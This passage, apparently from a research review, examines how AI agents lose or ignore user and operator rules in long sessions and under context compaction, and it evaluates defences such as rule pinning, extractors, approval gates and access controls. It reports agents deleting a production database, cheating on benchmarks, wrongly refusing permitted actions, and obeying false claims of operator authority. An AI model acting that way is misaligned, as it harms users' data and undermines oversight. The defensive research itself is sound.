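Chance alone can't explain the difference between Chen's result and the finding of no violations in 20 cases. If agents broke each missing rule with a probability of 38%, independently of the others, the chance of no violations would be 0.62²⁰, or about one in 14,000. If the true rate were 5 in 48, as in the supplementary test, the chance would be about 11%. The absence of violations is therefore evidence against a high violation rate on those tasks, but not against a rate of one in ten.

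Differences in the final request probably explain much of the gap. Chen's agents had to decide whether to do something the user had just asked for. A neutral request to finish a task leaves the agent free to choose a safe method, and the workflows in *Ghost in the Context* offered one, such as exporting a redacted document or asking for approval. When the final request in the supplementary test conflicted with the rule, violations rose from 5 to 11 in 48 without the rule and stayed at zero with the rule visible.

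The type of forbidden act also matters. The supplementary tasks involved revealing secret information and switching off access controls, which closely resemble the tasks on which Chen's agents rarely or never misbehaved. On this reading, the two papers agree. Models mostly avoid acts that look dangerous, with or without a rule, but perform ordinary acts that only a local rule forbids.

The size of the effect also depends on which models are tested. In another supplementary run, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters proposed unsafe actions in 28.6% of cases with the rule visible and 38.1% without it, but with only 21 pairs, the difference could easily be chance. Compaction makes less difference to a model that often breaks the rule even when it is visible. Unusable output can also hide violations, because an agent that fails to produce a valid action can't produce a forbidden one.

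Pressure on the context affects the first factor in the formula, the chance that the rule disappears. Chen compacted every session and deliberately kept the summaries short, so most of them lost the rule. An agent that rarely fills its context window would break rules much less often overall, even if it broke every rule it lost.

### What stronger models might change

None of the models in these experiments is among the strongest available in late 2026. More capable models might keep more rules in their summaries, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the tests by Salle and colleagues. They might also be better at recognising, without being told, that an irreversible act needs approval.

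Greater capability is less likely to help once an arbitrary rule has been lost. Even a very capable agent could not work out that its employer had set a spending limit of $100 rather than $200. In Chen's test, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest violation rate when it received no rule, at 63%, and one of the lowest after compaction, at 4%. The low rate after compaction came from retaining the rule, not from guessing it.

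A capable agent could look for the missing rule before it acts, for example by searching the original conversation on disk. The tests gave agents little opportunity to do this, because Chen's agents had to answer with a single tool call and the inbox agent had no tool for reading its earlier history.

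## Experiments in which nothing is discarded

The simplest way to avoid losing a rule is to keep the whole history, but the agent may still break the rule. In one set of long sessions where the harness removed nothing, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a prohibition on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. The size of this decline varies widely across models and rules, and its cause is still in dispute.

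### Eight rules in a debugging session

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials on 12 models. In each trial, a scripted user asked for help with a web application that had lost its connection to a cache. At turn 2, the user told the model to read a policy file and acknowledge its eight rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. The user then kept asking the model to continue, and requested a detailed incident report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. A program checked the report against each rule by matching text.

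These are the rates at which Mistral Large 3 obeyed each rule, with about 30 trials behind each figure.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
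| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No use of the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

With 30 trials, the 95% confidence intervals for the bullet-point rule are roughly 56% to 86% at turn 5 and 19% to 51% at turn 16, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But Gamage's broader claim, that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, rests mainly on two of the five prohibitions. Long technical reports often use bullet points and code, while a writer can easily go a page without "however". Gamage ran no trials without the policy file, so some of the high scores may come from reports that would have complied anyway.

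Results from other models complicate the claim further. Qwen 3.5 followed the bullet-point rule in 60% of trials at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25, and always included the incident number. But it added the required audit tag in only 47% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 25, so models can fail to follow requirements too. Nemotron 120B's compliance with the bullet-point rule rose and fell without a steady decline. Gemma 4 31B broke no rule in 178 trials under the same conditions, so long sessions don't affect every model this way.

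Gamage recorded results for individual rules for only these four models. For the other eight, the data show only whether a report broke at least one rule. GPT-4o-mini's reports broke at least one in every trial, even at turn 5, so this measure can't show a later decline.

An agent that still follows one rule may be breaking another, which matters for anyone monitoring it. At turn 13, all of Mistral's reports contained the incident number, but 63% broke the bullet-point rule. A supervisor who checked only for the incident number would have concluded that the agent was still following the policy.

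### Two explanations for the decline

Gamage attributes the decline to attention. When a model produces a token, it assigns a weight to each earlier token, and in the standard design these weights add up to 1. If the weights were equal, a 12-token rule would get 0.45% of the total in a context of 2,639 tokens, the average at the start of the shorter sessions. In a context of 35,000 tokens, about the longest in the study, it would get 0.03%. Real models weight tokens very unequally, so a model can still attend strongly to an old rule, but a longer context has more text that can draw weight away from it. On this account, prohibitions are affected most because the model has to suppress a habit every time it writes.

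The rival explanation is that models copy their own earlier replies. A reply that begins with "STATUS:" is an example for the next one. When the policy forbids bullet points, a reply that complies contains nothing distinctive to copy, but a reply that uses them is an example of breaking the rule. One mistake could therefore lead the model to drift further from the policy, however much attention it paid to the policy file.

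Gamage argues that copying can't fully explain the results, because it should have made obedience to the requirements high from turn 5. But a model has few earlier replies to copy at turn 5. Nemotron began its reports with "STATUS:" 57% of the time at turn 5 and 100% at turn 10, and the share of reports that included the incident number rose from 37% at turn 5 to 100% at turn 25. Copying would produce a gradual rise like this, which is hard to explain by attention spreading over more text.

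The study compared three conditions to answer a different question: whether extra text does harm through its length or its content. In the first, the model had only three basic tools. In the second, the harness added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third replaced these with descriptions of 20 neutral monitoring tools.

Gamage ran all three conditions on only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The cloud tools raised the share of reports that broke a rule by 12.7 percentage points for Gemini and 7.3 for Llama. The neutral tools reproduced 38% of that increase for Gemini and none of it for Llama, although their descriptions were longer. So in these two models, the content of the added text mattered more than its length. Across the whole study, failures became more common as the number of tokens grew, but this correlation doesn't show that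 length caused them.

Mistral had no neutral condition. Adding the cloud tools lowered its compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5, but from turn 10 onwards it did no worse with the tools than without them. Ten thousand extra tokens of tool descriptions therefore affected compliance less than another 11 turns of conversation did. This may be because the extra turns contained the model's own bullet points. It may also be because harnesses usually put tool descriptions before the conversation, so the descriptions would not have come between the rule and the report.

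As Gamage acknowledges, the design can't separate fading attention to the policy from the model copying its own earlier violations. A further test could separate them by giving the model an artificial history in which every earlier reply obeyed the policy. If bullet points returned just as often at turn 25, earlier violations would not be the cause. Restating the policy addresses fading attention, but if the model is copying its violations, the harness might also need to remove or correct them.

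### From bullet points to deleted files

Gamage chose formatting rules because a program can check them without a judge, and argues that they resemble security rules. "Never use bullet points" and "never disclose internal host names" both require a model to leave out something it would otherwise write, and the model learned neither rule in safety training.

The resemblance is only partial. Almost every paragraph of a technical report gives a model an opportunity to use a list, whereas a coding agent may come across a directory it might delete only once in a session. A model may also treat a style rule as less important than a rule about credentials. In ConstraintRot, whose rules mostly limit actions, Chen found no violations while the rule was visible, though the sessions were much shorter. Gamage lists a direct test of security rules as the next experiment. Several of the 12 models, including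 Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, were also already about two years old.

### What length does to other abilities

Before anyone measured obedience to rules this way, researchers had noticed that models use long inputs unevenly. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on simple tasks, varying the input length while keeping the difficulty constant. One task was to answer a question about a user's past conversations. The models did much better with about 300 tokens of relevant text than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens, which contained the same facts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history lacked the dates it needed, although they were there.

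Chroma also found that a single sentence resembling the correct answer lowered performance, and that such sentences did more damage in longer inputs. An agent's history can contain many near-copies of a rule, such as log messages that begin "do not delete", and these might interfere with the rule in the same way. But the tests covered retrieval and copying, and Chroma does not explain the cause. The company sells software for retrieving relevant text, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

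Long inputs can also change what a model refuses to do. *When Refusals Fail* tested four models on harmful and harmless tasks that required tools, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half the original rate according to its results. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also fell by half, so the rise in its refusals doesn't show that it became more careful.

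These refusals come from training, so compaction can't remove them, but a long context can apparently disturb them. In the two models tested with padding in different positions, performance fell faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. Padding after the task put the instructions far from the point where the agent had to act. Wang and colleagues found that distance had a similar effect on whether compactors kept a rule.

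### Rules that newer models can recite

More recent results are less uniform. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a lasting rule, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, and then asked questions that invited longer answers. On average, the models met both the rule and the current request 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, which is evidence against a general decline over short conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded only 62.4% of the time and accounted for about 47 of the roughly 79 failures.

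Zhu and Yuan also copied each conversation just before the test question and asked the copy to state the rule. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could do so. An agent's ability to recite a rule is therefore poor evidence that it will follow the rule. The rate was still 84.4% without Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that leaves only about 32 failures.

Work under long policies is harder. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) had agents do office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The longest handbook was about 79,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token context window. One task was to schedule three exit interviews in a calendar that already held 283 events, and the agent failed unless the calendar ended up with exactly 286. The best of 30 model configurations, which used Claude Fable 5, passed every check in 36.2% of trials.

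An agent can fail nearly two thirds of trials while breaking a much smaller share of the rules. A task has 12.7 checks on average, and an agent that passed each one independently 92% of the time would pass all of them in about 35% of trials. Only 28% of the checks concern forbidden outcomes, and the agents had to find and open the handbook themselves, so some may have missed the relevant page. But Panavas and colleagues also describe agents that performed a required check and then acted against its result, and others that followed an unauthorised request from a colleague. A larger context window would not have prevented either mistake.

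### More rules, or more pressure to finish

The number of rules is one of several things besides length that can make an agent break a rule it still has. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that most models can handle only one or two rules if 90% of responses must satisfy every rule, and that the best model, GPT-5.5, can handle about six. Much of this is because small chances of breaking each rule add up. A model that follows each rule 98% of the time, independently of the others, will follow every rule about 90% of the time if it has five and about 67% if it has twenty. Adding a style rule need not make the agent more likely to break the codebase rule, but an agent with twenty rules will probably break at least one more often than an agent with five.

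*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) found that coding agents did worse as requirements increased, mostly because they wrote faulty code and not because they broke the requirements. The agents were asked to build the same web service with more and more requirements about its architecture and database. Among the more capable configurations, the share of tests passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, broken requirements accounted for only 1% of failed runs, and leaving these violations out of the scoring barely changed the overall decline. The study also varied the number of requirements and not the length of the context, so it provides little evidence about whether agents forget rules.

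Pressure to complete the task has a clearer effect on obedience. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) describes three tasks that an agent could not complete without breaking a documented rule. Adding a harness that pushed the agent to keep working raised the violation rate from 38.9% to 68.8% across three open-weight models. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), 12 open models broke rules more often when the rules were placed in their working environment than when the user stated them. Most of these violations came after the model had read the rule and written it down. Long sessions often combine such pressure with a long history, so a violation late in a session may not be due to the length of the history.

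### What a larger window can fix

A larger window delays compaction, so a rule stays in context longer. But Gamage's sessions never exceeded about 35,000 tokens, so the models that broke the bullet-point rule had plenty of unused space. Grok 4 Fast's performance declined sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, even though its window was 2 million.

A model can obey a rule less often when it keeps its full history than when most of the text around the rule is discarded. In Wang and colleagues' tool-use test, gpt-oss-120b obeyed a rule far more often when the rule came directly after a summary than when it was in the first message of the full history. A rule specific to the session has to be in the context to have any effect, and it seems to have more effect when there is less other text in the context.

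That comparison both moved the rule next to the question and shortened the context. Putting the rule at the end of the full history would show how much of the gain came from position alone. If position accounted for nearly all of the gain, a harness could repeat the rule before each risky action and keep the rest of the history. Otherwise, removing old logs would itself help the agent obey the rule, as long as the rule was kept.

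## Tests of keeping rules in a separate store

Agents in Chen's main tests never broke a rule that the harness stored outside the history and restored word for word after compaction. Once someone has identified a rule, a harness can therefore keep it separate from disposable content. It is harder to find rules in ordinary conversation, remove expired ones, and make sure the agent obeys the rest.

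### Pinning

Chen calls the method constraint pinning. The harness copies the rule into a separate buffer that the compactor never touches. After each compaction, the harness adds the stored rule to the new context word for word, and at every step it checks that the context still contains the rule. In the running example, pinning would increase the compacted context from 7,000 tokens to 7,012, and the agent would still have the words "do not delete the codebase" when it reached the old source directory.

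None of the seven models tested on ConstraintRot broke a pinned rule in 189 episodes, while compaction alone led to violations in 30% of episodes. A larger repetition with five models also found no violations (95% confidence interval: 0 to 1.4%). The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning worked with all four shortening methods that Chen compared, because it doesn't depend on what the compactor keeps.

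An agent that refused everything would also have a violation rate of zero, so Chen had three models attempt seven permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something below the spending limit. The agents completed 99% of 84 attempts with the rule pinned, compared with 90% with the rule in the full history, where they wrongly refused the rest. Chen suggests that an explicit pinned rule helps the agent tell permitted actions from forbidden ones, though the shorter context may also have helped.

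Chen compared pinning with two other protections, using three models and five organisational rules.

| Protection | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| A prompt that marks outside text as untrusted data | 43% |
| Rule in the system message | 0% |
| Pinned rule | 0% |

The prompt about untrusted data didn't help because labelling the remaining text can't restore a rule that the summary left out. Putting rules in the system message worked as well as pinning them, but usually only the developer or operator can write to that message. A pinned buffer can also hold a rule that arrives during the session.

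These tests show that pinning preserves a rule, but not that a harness can identify one. Each scenario stated the policy in a designated message, so the pinned text was already known to be a rule. The agent also made only one decision per episode, and restoring the rule was less effective in the longer inbox experiment.

### Saving the whole history

A harness could save its full history and let the agent look up what it needs, so that the harness doesn't have to identify the rules. Salle and colleagues tested a harness that wrote the full history to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary. On PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same as with ordinary summaries, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

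The team compared task scores but did not measure whether agents recovered missing rules. An agent usually has no reason to look for a rule it has lost, so the harness should deliver the rule to the agent.

Changing the model that writes the summaries can also keep more rules, but Salle and colleagues found that it can lower task performance. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43, though Claude Opus 4.6's score did not clearly change. Pinning avoids this drop because the same model still writes the summary.

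### An extractor that finds the rules

Pinning requires rules that have already been identified, and the extractor built by Wang and colleagues tries to identify them. It runs on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, without further training. After each user message, the harness gives the extractor that message, the assistant's previous reply, and a registry of the rules found so far. The previous reply is included only to resolve references, such as "that" in "do that going forward".

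Most messages contain no lasting rule, so the extractor returns an empty list by default. When it finds a rule, it restates the rule in one sentence and copies a short piece of the user's message as evidence. At compaction, the harness adds the registry after the summary.

The table shows averages over the six compactors that the team tested on 100,000-token histories.

| | Tool use | Research | Chat |
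|---|---|---|---|
| Rules kept in the summary | 11.6% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Rules kept in the registry | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| Compliance with the summary alone | 54.4% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Compliance with the registry added | 96.2% | 96.3% | 93.4% |
| Compliance with the original rule added | 98.4% | 96.0% | 94.4% |

A small model can therefore find most of these rules, and does so quickly. The chat histories averaged 257 user messages, and the extractor took at most 12.93 seconds per history, or about 0.05 seconds per message.

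Compliance is easy in this two-choice test, so the share of rules that the extractor missed is more informative. It found 97.1% of preferences but only 88.2% of the rules that limit actions, and 82.7% of such rules in chat. The extractor therefore does worst on rules such as waiting for the user's approval, which matter most for an agent with a delete tool. Even if it finds each rule 93% of the time, independently of the others, it will miss at least one in about 30% of sessions where a user gives five rules.

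Real rules may also be harder to recognise. The extractor mainly checks whether an instruction would still apply several turns later, and the test rules almost stated this by beginning "For the rest of this session". The extractor is also supposed to skip instructions that apply only to the current task. In the running example, the user gives the task and the rule in the same sentence, so the extractor might treat "do not delete the codebase" as part of the clean-up and leave it out.

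Many agents could use a simpler method. The harness could keep every user message word for word, as OpenAI's compaction reportedly does, and lose none of the user's rules. The research histories contained only one user message each, and the tool-use histories about nine. An extractor is more useful when a session has hundreds of user messages or when users paste in long logs. However, its one-sentence restatement of a rule may be weaker than what the user wrote. The harness could reduce that risk by inserting the copied evidence alongside the restatement.

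### Revoked, conflicting and mistaken entries

Wang and colleagues describe no step for removing entries from the registry, so outdated and contradictory rules can build up. The check for duplicates could make this worse. Suppose the user says "ask before you delete anything", later says "stop asking, just do it", and then repeats the first instruction. Because that instruction matches an existing entry, the extractor may not add it again. The last entry would then be "stop asking, just do it", and an agent that gives priority to the latest entry would keep deleting without approval. Moving a repeated rule to the end of the registry would fix this.

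The team does not report how often the extractor makes false detections. Its compliance test covers only the inserted rule, so an invented rule would usually leave the score unchanged. The team could measure false detections by running the extractor on histories without inserted rules and counting the entries it produces. It could then give those entries to an agent and test whether the agent refuses permitted actions, as Chen did for pinning.

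The extractor ignores files, web pages and tool results, so a command planted in a web page cannot enter the registry. But it also misses rules that the agent reads in documents, such as a company email policy. An administrator could add such a policy to the registry directly.

A registry built only from user messages can still include text the user didn't write. If a user pastes a log into the chat, a line such as "never remove this directory" could be recorded as the user's own rule.

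### Repeating rules during a session

Pinning and the extractor restore rules at compaction, but the agent may then read another 90,000 tokens before the next one. Gamage proposes reinserting rules at intervals, before the session reaches what the paper calls the safe turn depth. This is the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%, estimated by drawing a straight line between the two nearest turns tested. For example, if compliance were 60% at turn 10 and 40% at turn 13, the safe turn depth would be

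10 + (60 − 50) ÷ (60 − 40) × 3 = 11.5

Gamage states that, in the condition with 20 extra cloud tools, reinserting the rules restores compliance if it is done before 10.6 turns for Mistral Large 3 and 7.1 turns for Qwen 3.5.

This is plausible, since Wang and colleagues found that a nearby rule has more influence. But a threshold of 50% is much too low for a rule against deletion, because by then the agent is breaking the rule half the time. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for Mistral that runs from turn 5.0 to turn 16.7.

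Repeating a rule frequently uses so few tokens that precise timing is unnecessary. Reinserting a 12-token rule every five turns adds 240 tokens over 100 turns. The harness could also wait until the model proposes a deletion, then hold the call, show the model the rule, and ask it to confirm or cancel.

Repeating a rule helps less when an agent reads it and disregards it. In the ProgramBench runs by Salle and colleagues, agents began to break the rules against cheating before the first compaction, while those rules were still in the context, so better storage would not have prevented those early violations.

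### Provenance and reserved space

*Ghost in the Context* describes a more elaborate design called ControlCapsule, which keeps trusted rules in a registry outside the conversation. Each entry records who issued the rule, whom it binds, which action and object it covers, and any condition or order of priority. For the codebase rule, the entry would name the user as the issuer, deletion as the forbidden action, and the source directory as the object, identified by its full path to guard against misbinding.

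A rule's authority comes from the channel through which the harness received it, so text on a web page can't gain authority by being labeled a policy. The design allows a classifier to rank rules by relevance, but not to grant authority. Wang and colleagues' extractor meets this requirement only partly, because the harness can identify the user as the sender of a message, but a model selects which words in it are a rule.

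ControlCapsule also reserves space for rules and checks that they fit. If they don't fit, the harness can split the task, request more space, refer the matter to a person, or block actions that affect the outside world, but it must not shorten the rules.

The paper tests this check on 48 simulated cases in which rules compete for limited space. An active rule is one that could apply to the current task.

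| Method | Continued with active rules missing | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | 25 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Pinning with a check that the rules fit | 0 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| ControlCapsule, compact format | 0 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| ControlCapsule, verbose format | 0 of 48 | 31 of 48 |

Without the check, pinning failed in more than half the cases, and the agent would have continued with only some of its rules. Adding the check was enough to prevent this. The full ControlCapsule design was no safer in this test and stopped more often, because its records take up more space than the plain text of the rules. The paper concludes that ControlCapsule has no measured advantage over reinserting the exact rules with a check.

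Selecting the relevant rules also matters. When the harness had to include every stored rule, it stopped in all 48 cases, although the active rules alone would have fitted in 23 of them.

The cases were built to create overload, so they don't show how often it happens in practice. The results also cover only what reached the model, not what an agent did next. Ordinary rules will rarely cause overload. Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 others and found no violations in 60 episodes. Sixteen rules of 47 tokens each take up only about 750 tokens, while a company handbook is more likely to exceed the reserved space.

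### Enforcement outside the context

The methods described so far mostly work by showing the model a rule, which it can still disobey. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026), an IBM researcher and co-author of the ConPact paper, calls reliance on a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. Baracaldo classifies rules by how precisely someone can define them, and enforcement methods by whether they offer a guarantee. Only a model can apply a vague rule, such as one against flattery, but software should enforce a precise one, such as a rule about access to a database.

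In one of Baracaldo's main examples, a coding agent deleted a production database, much as in the incident Lemkin reported. Baracaldo attributes the deletion to relying on a prompt when access controls were available. The prompt is still useful as guidance, because an agent that knows about a restriction can plan accordingly instead of repeatedly attempting actions that will be refused.

Baracaldo recommends a design in which an enforcement point intercepts each tool call, and a separate program checks the call against stored rules and allows or denies it. Administrators can change the rules without changing the agent. Compaction does not affect these rules because they are not in the context.

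Many local rules are precise enough for a program to enforce. The program that Chen used to detect violations could instead have run before each tool call and blocked forbidden calls, even if the summary had lost the rules. The table applies this approach to rules that a user might give in the running example.

| The user's rule | Control outside the context | What the model still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
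| "No deletion" | Read-only access to the repository | Nothing, but it can't do the clean-up |
| "Do not delete the codebase" | Permission to delete only in cache and build folders | Which files in those folders to remove |
| "Ask me before you delete anything" | A gate that holds each deletion until the user approves it | What to propose |
| "Leave the archive alone until Friday" | A block on that folder that ends on Friday | Nothing |
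| "Remove only what I would not miss" | None that captures the rule | What the user would miss |

A rule against deleting files is easy to enforce with permissions, because the operating system can refuse to change any file. The permissions should protect the files instead of blocking particular commands, since an agent can also destroy a file by overwriting it.

The rule "Do not delete the codebase" requires someone to decide which folders count as the codebase. Listing what the agent may delete is safer than listing what it must keep. In the earlier example where the build loads a parser from a folder called old, a ban on deleting the main source directory would still let the agent delete that folder. Permission to delete only caches and build output would protect it, even if nobody knew about the parser. However, the agent couldn't remove old branches either, so in the earlier scoring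 example it would free 60 gigabytes instead of 70.

A program cannot look up which files the user would miss. A developer could substitute a measurable rule, such as deleting only files that nobody has opened for a year, but the agent could then delete the only copy of an old dataset. When a rule depends on what the user would miss, approval gates and backups are more useful than a permission.

An approval gate would have stopped every unauthorised deletion in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, because the scripted user never approved any deletions. The gate must receive approval directly from the user rather than from text in the context, because the agent can write that text itself.

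Gates depend on people paying attention. A user who has to confirm 200 deletions one at a time may stop reading the prompts. Approving a fixed list is easier, but the harness must then allow only the items on that list.

A backup reduces the harm of a mistake but doesn't make the mistake less likely. If each session has a 1% chance of losing the codebase, and the loss would cost $10,000, the expected loss is $100 per session. If the user can restore everything from a backup for $50, the expected loss falls to 50 cents. This only works if the agent doesn't have permission to delete the backup. Backups don't help with disclosure, because nobody can reliably recall a contract that the agent has emailed to an outsider.

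### Unstated and expired rules

Chen limits pinning to rules that the harness can quote, so it doesn't cover rules that nobody states. Restricting access can cover some of these. An agent with no access to the payroll file can't send it to a stranger, even if nobody thought to forbid that. Someone still has to decide what access the agent needs, but doesn't have to foresee every mistake. Access limits don't help with unstated rules about how to use a tool the agent needs.

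Expired rules last longer in a separate store. A summary may drop an old rule by accident, but a separately stored rule returns to the context after every compaction until someone removes it. The permitted actions in Chen's test all complied with the rule in force, so they don't show how agents behave after an operator withdraws a rule.

Stored permissions are more dangerous when they expire without anyone noticing. Baracaldo describes a guard system that reuses workflows already labelled safe, which is a problem if the employee involved has since left the company. Each registry entry should therefore record when it expires, and the harness could ask the user about any remaining entries when a new task begins.

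Valid rules can also conflict. In Baracaldo's example, one policy restricts an agent from sending email while another requires it to alert an emergency contact. If administrators write rules in a formal language, software can detect such conflicts and apply an order of priority. It can also allow exceptions, as when a hospital lets an emergency doctor open the chart of another doctor's patient. Most systems for rules in ordinary language choose the policy whose text most resembles the request, but that doesn't establish which policy should prevail. Baracaldo regards this as an open problem.

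### False claims of authority

In Chen's tests, violations of pinned rules rose from 0% to 17% when recent text in the context falsely claimed the operator's authority. The rate was 10% when the pinned rule was labeled with its source. Each figure comes from 60 episodes, so the difference between 17% and 10% is about four episodes and could be due to chance.

Chen's explanation is that a model can't reliably distinguish a real policy change from a false one when both reach it as text in the context. An agent that rejected every apparent change would ignore real changes as well as false ones. Chen therefore calls for a trusted channel outside the context through which the operator can change a stored rule, and describes this as the central open problem for pinning.

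A settings page that requires the operator to log in would be a simple version of such a channel. For rules given in chat, the harness can already identify which messages came from the user's account. Before removing a rule from the registry, it could show the user a button to confirm the withdrawal. Neither method would require the model to decide who has authority.

Enforcing rules outside the context also limits what a deceived agent can do. Even if the agent believes that its spending limit no longer applies, a payment tool that enforces the limit will still block a purchase above $100. This protection covers only rules that a program can check. If false text convinced the agent that the user no longer cared about old files, the agent could still delete files the user would miss, in any folder where it has permission to delete.
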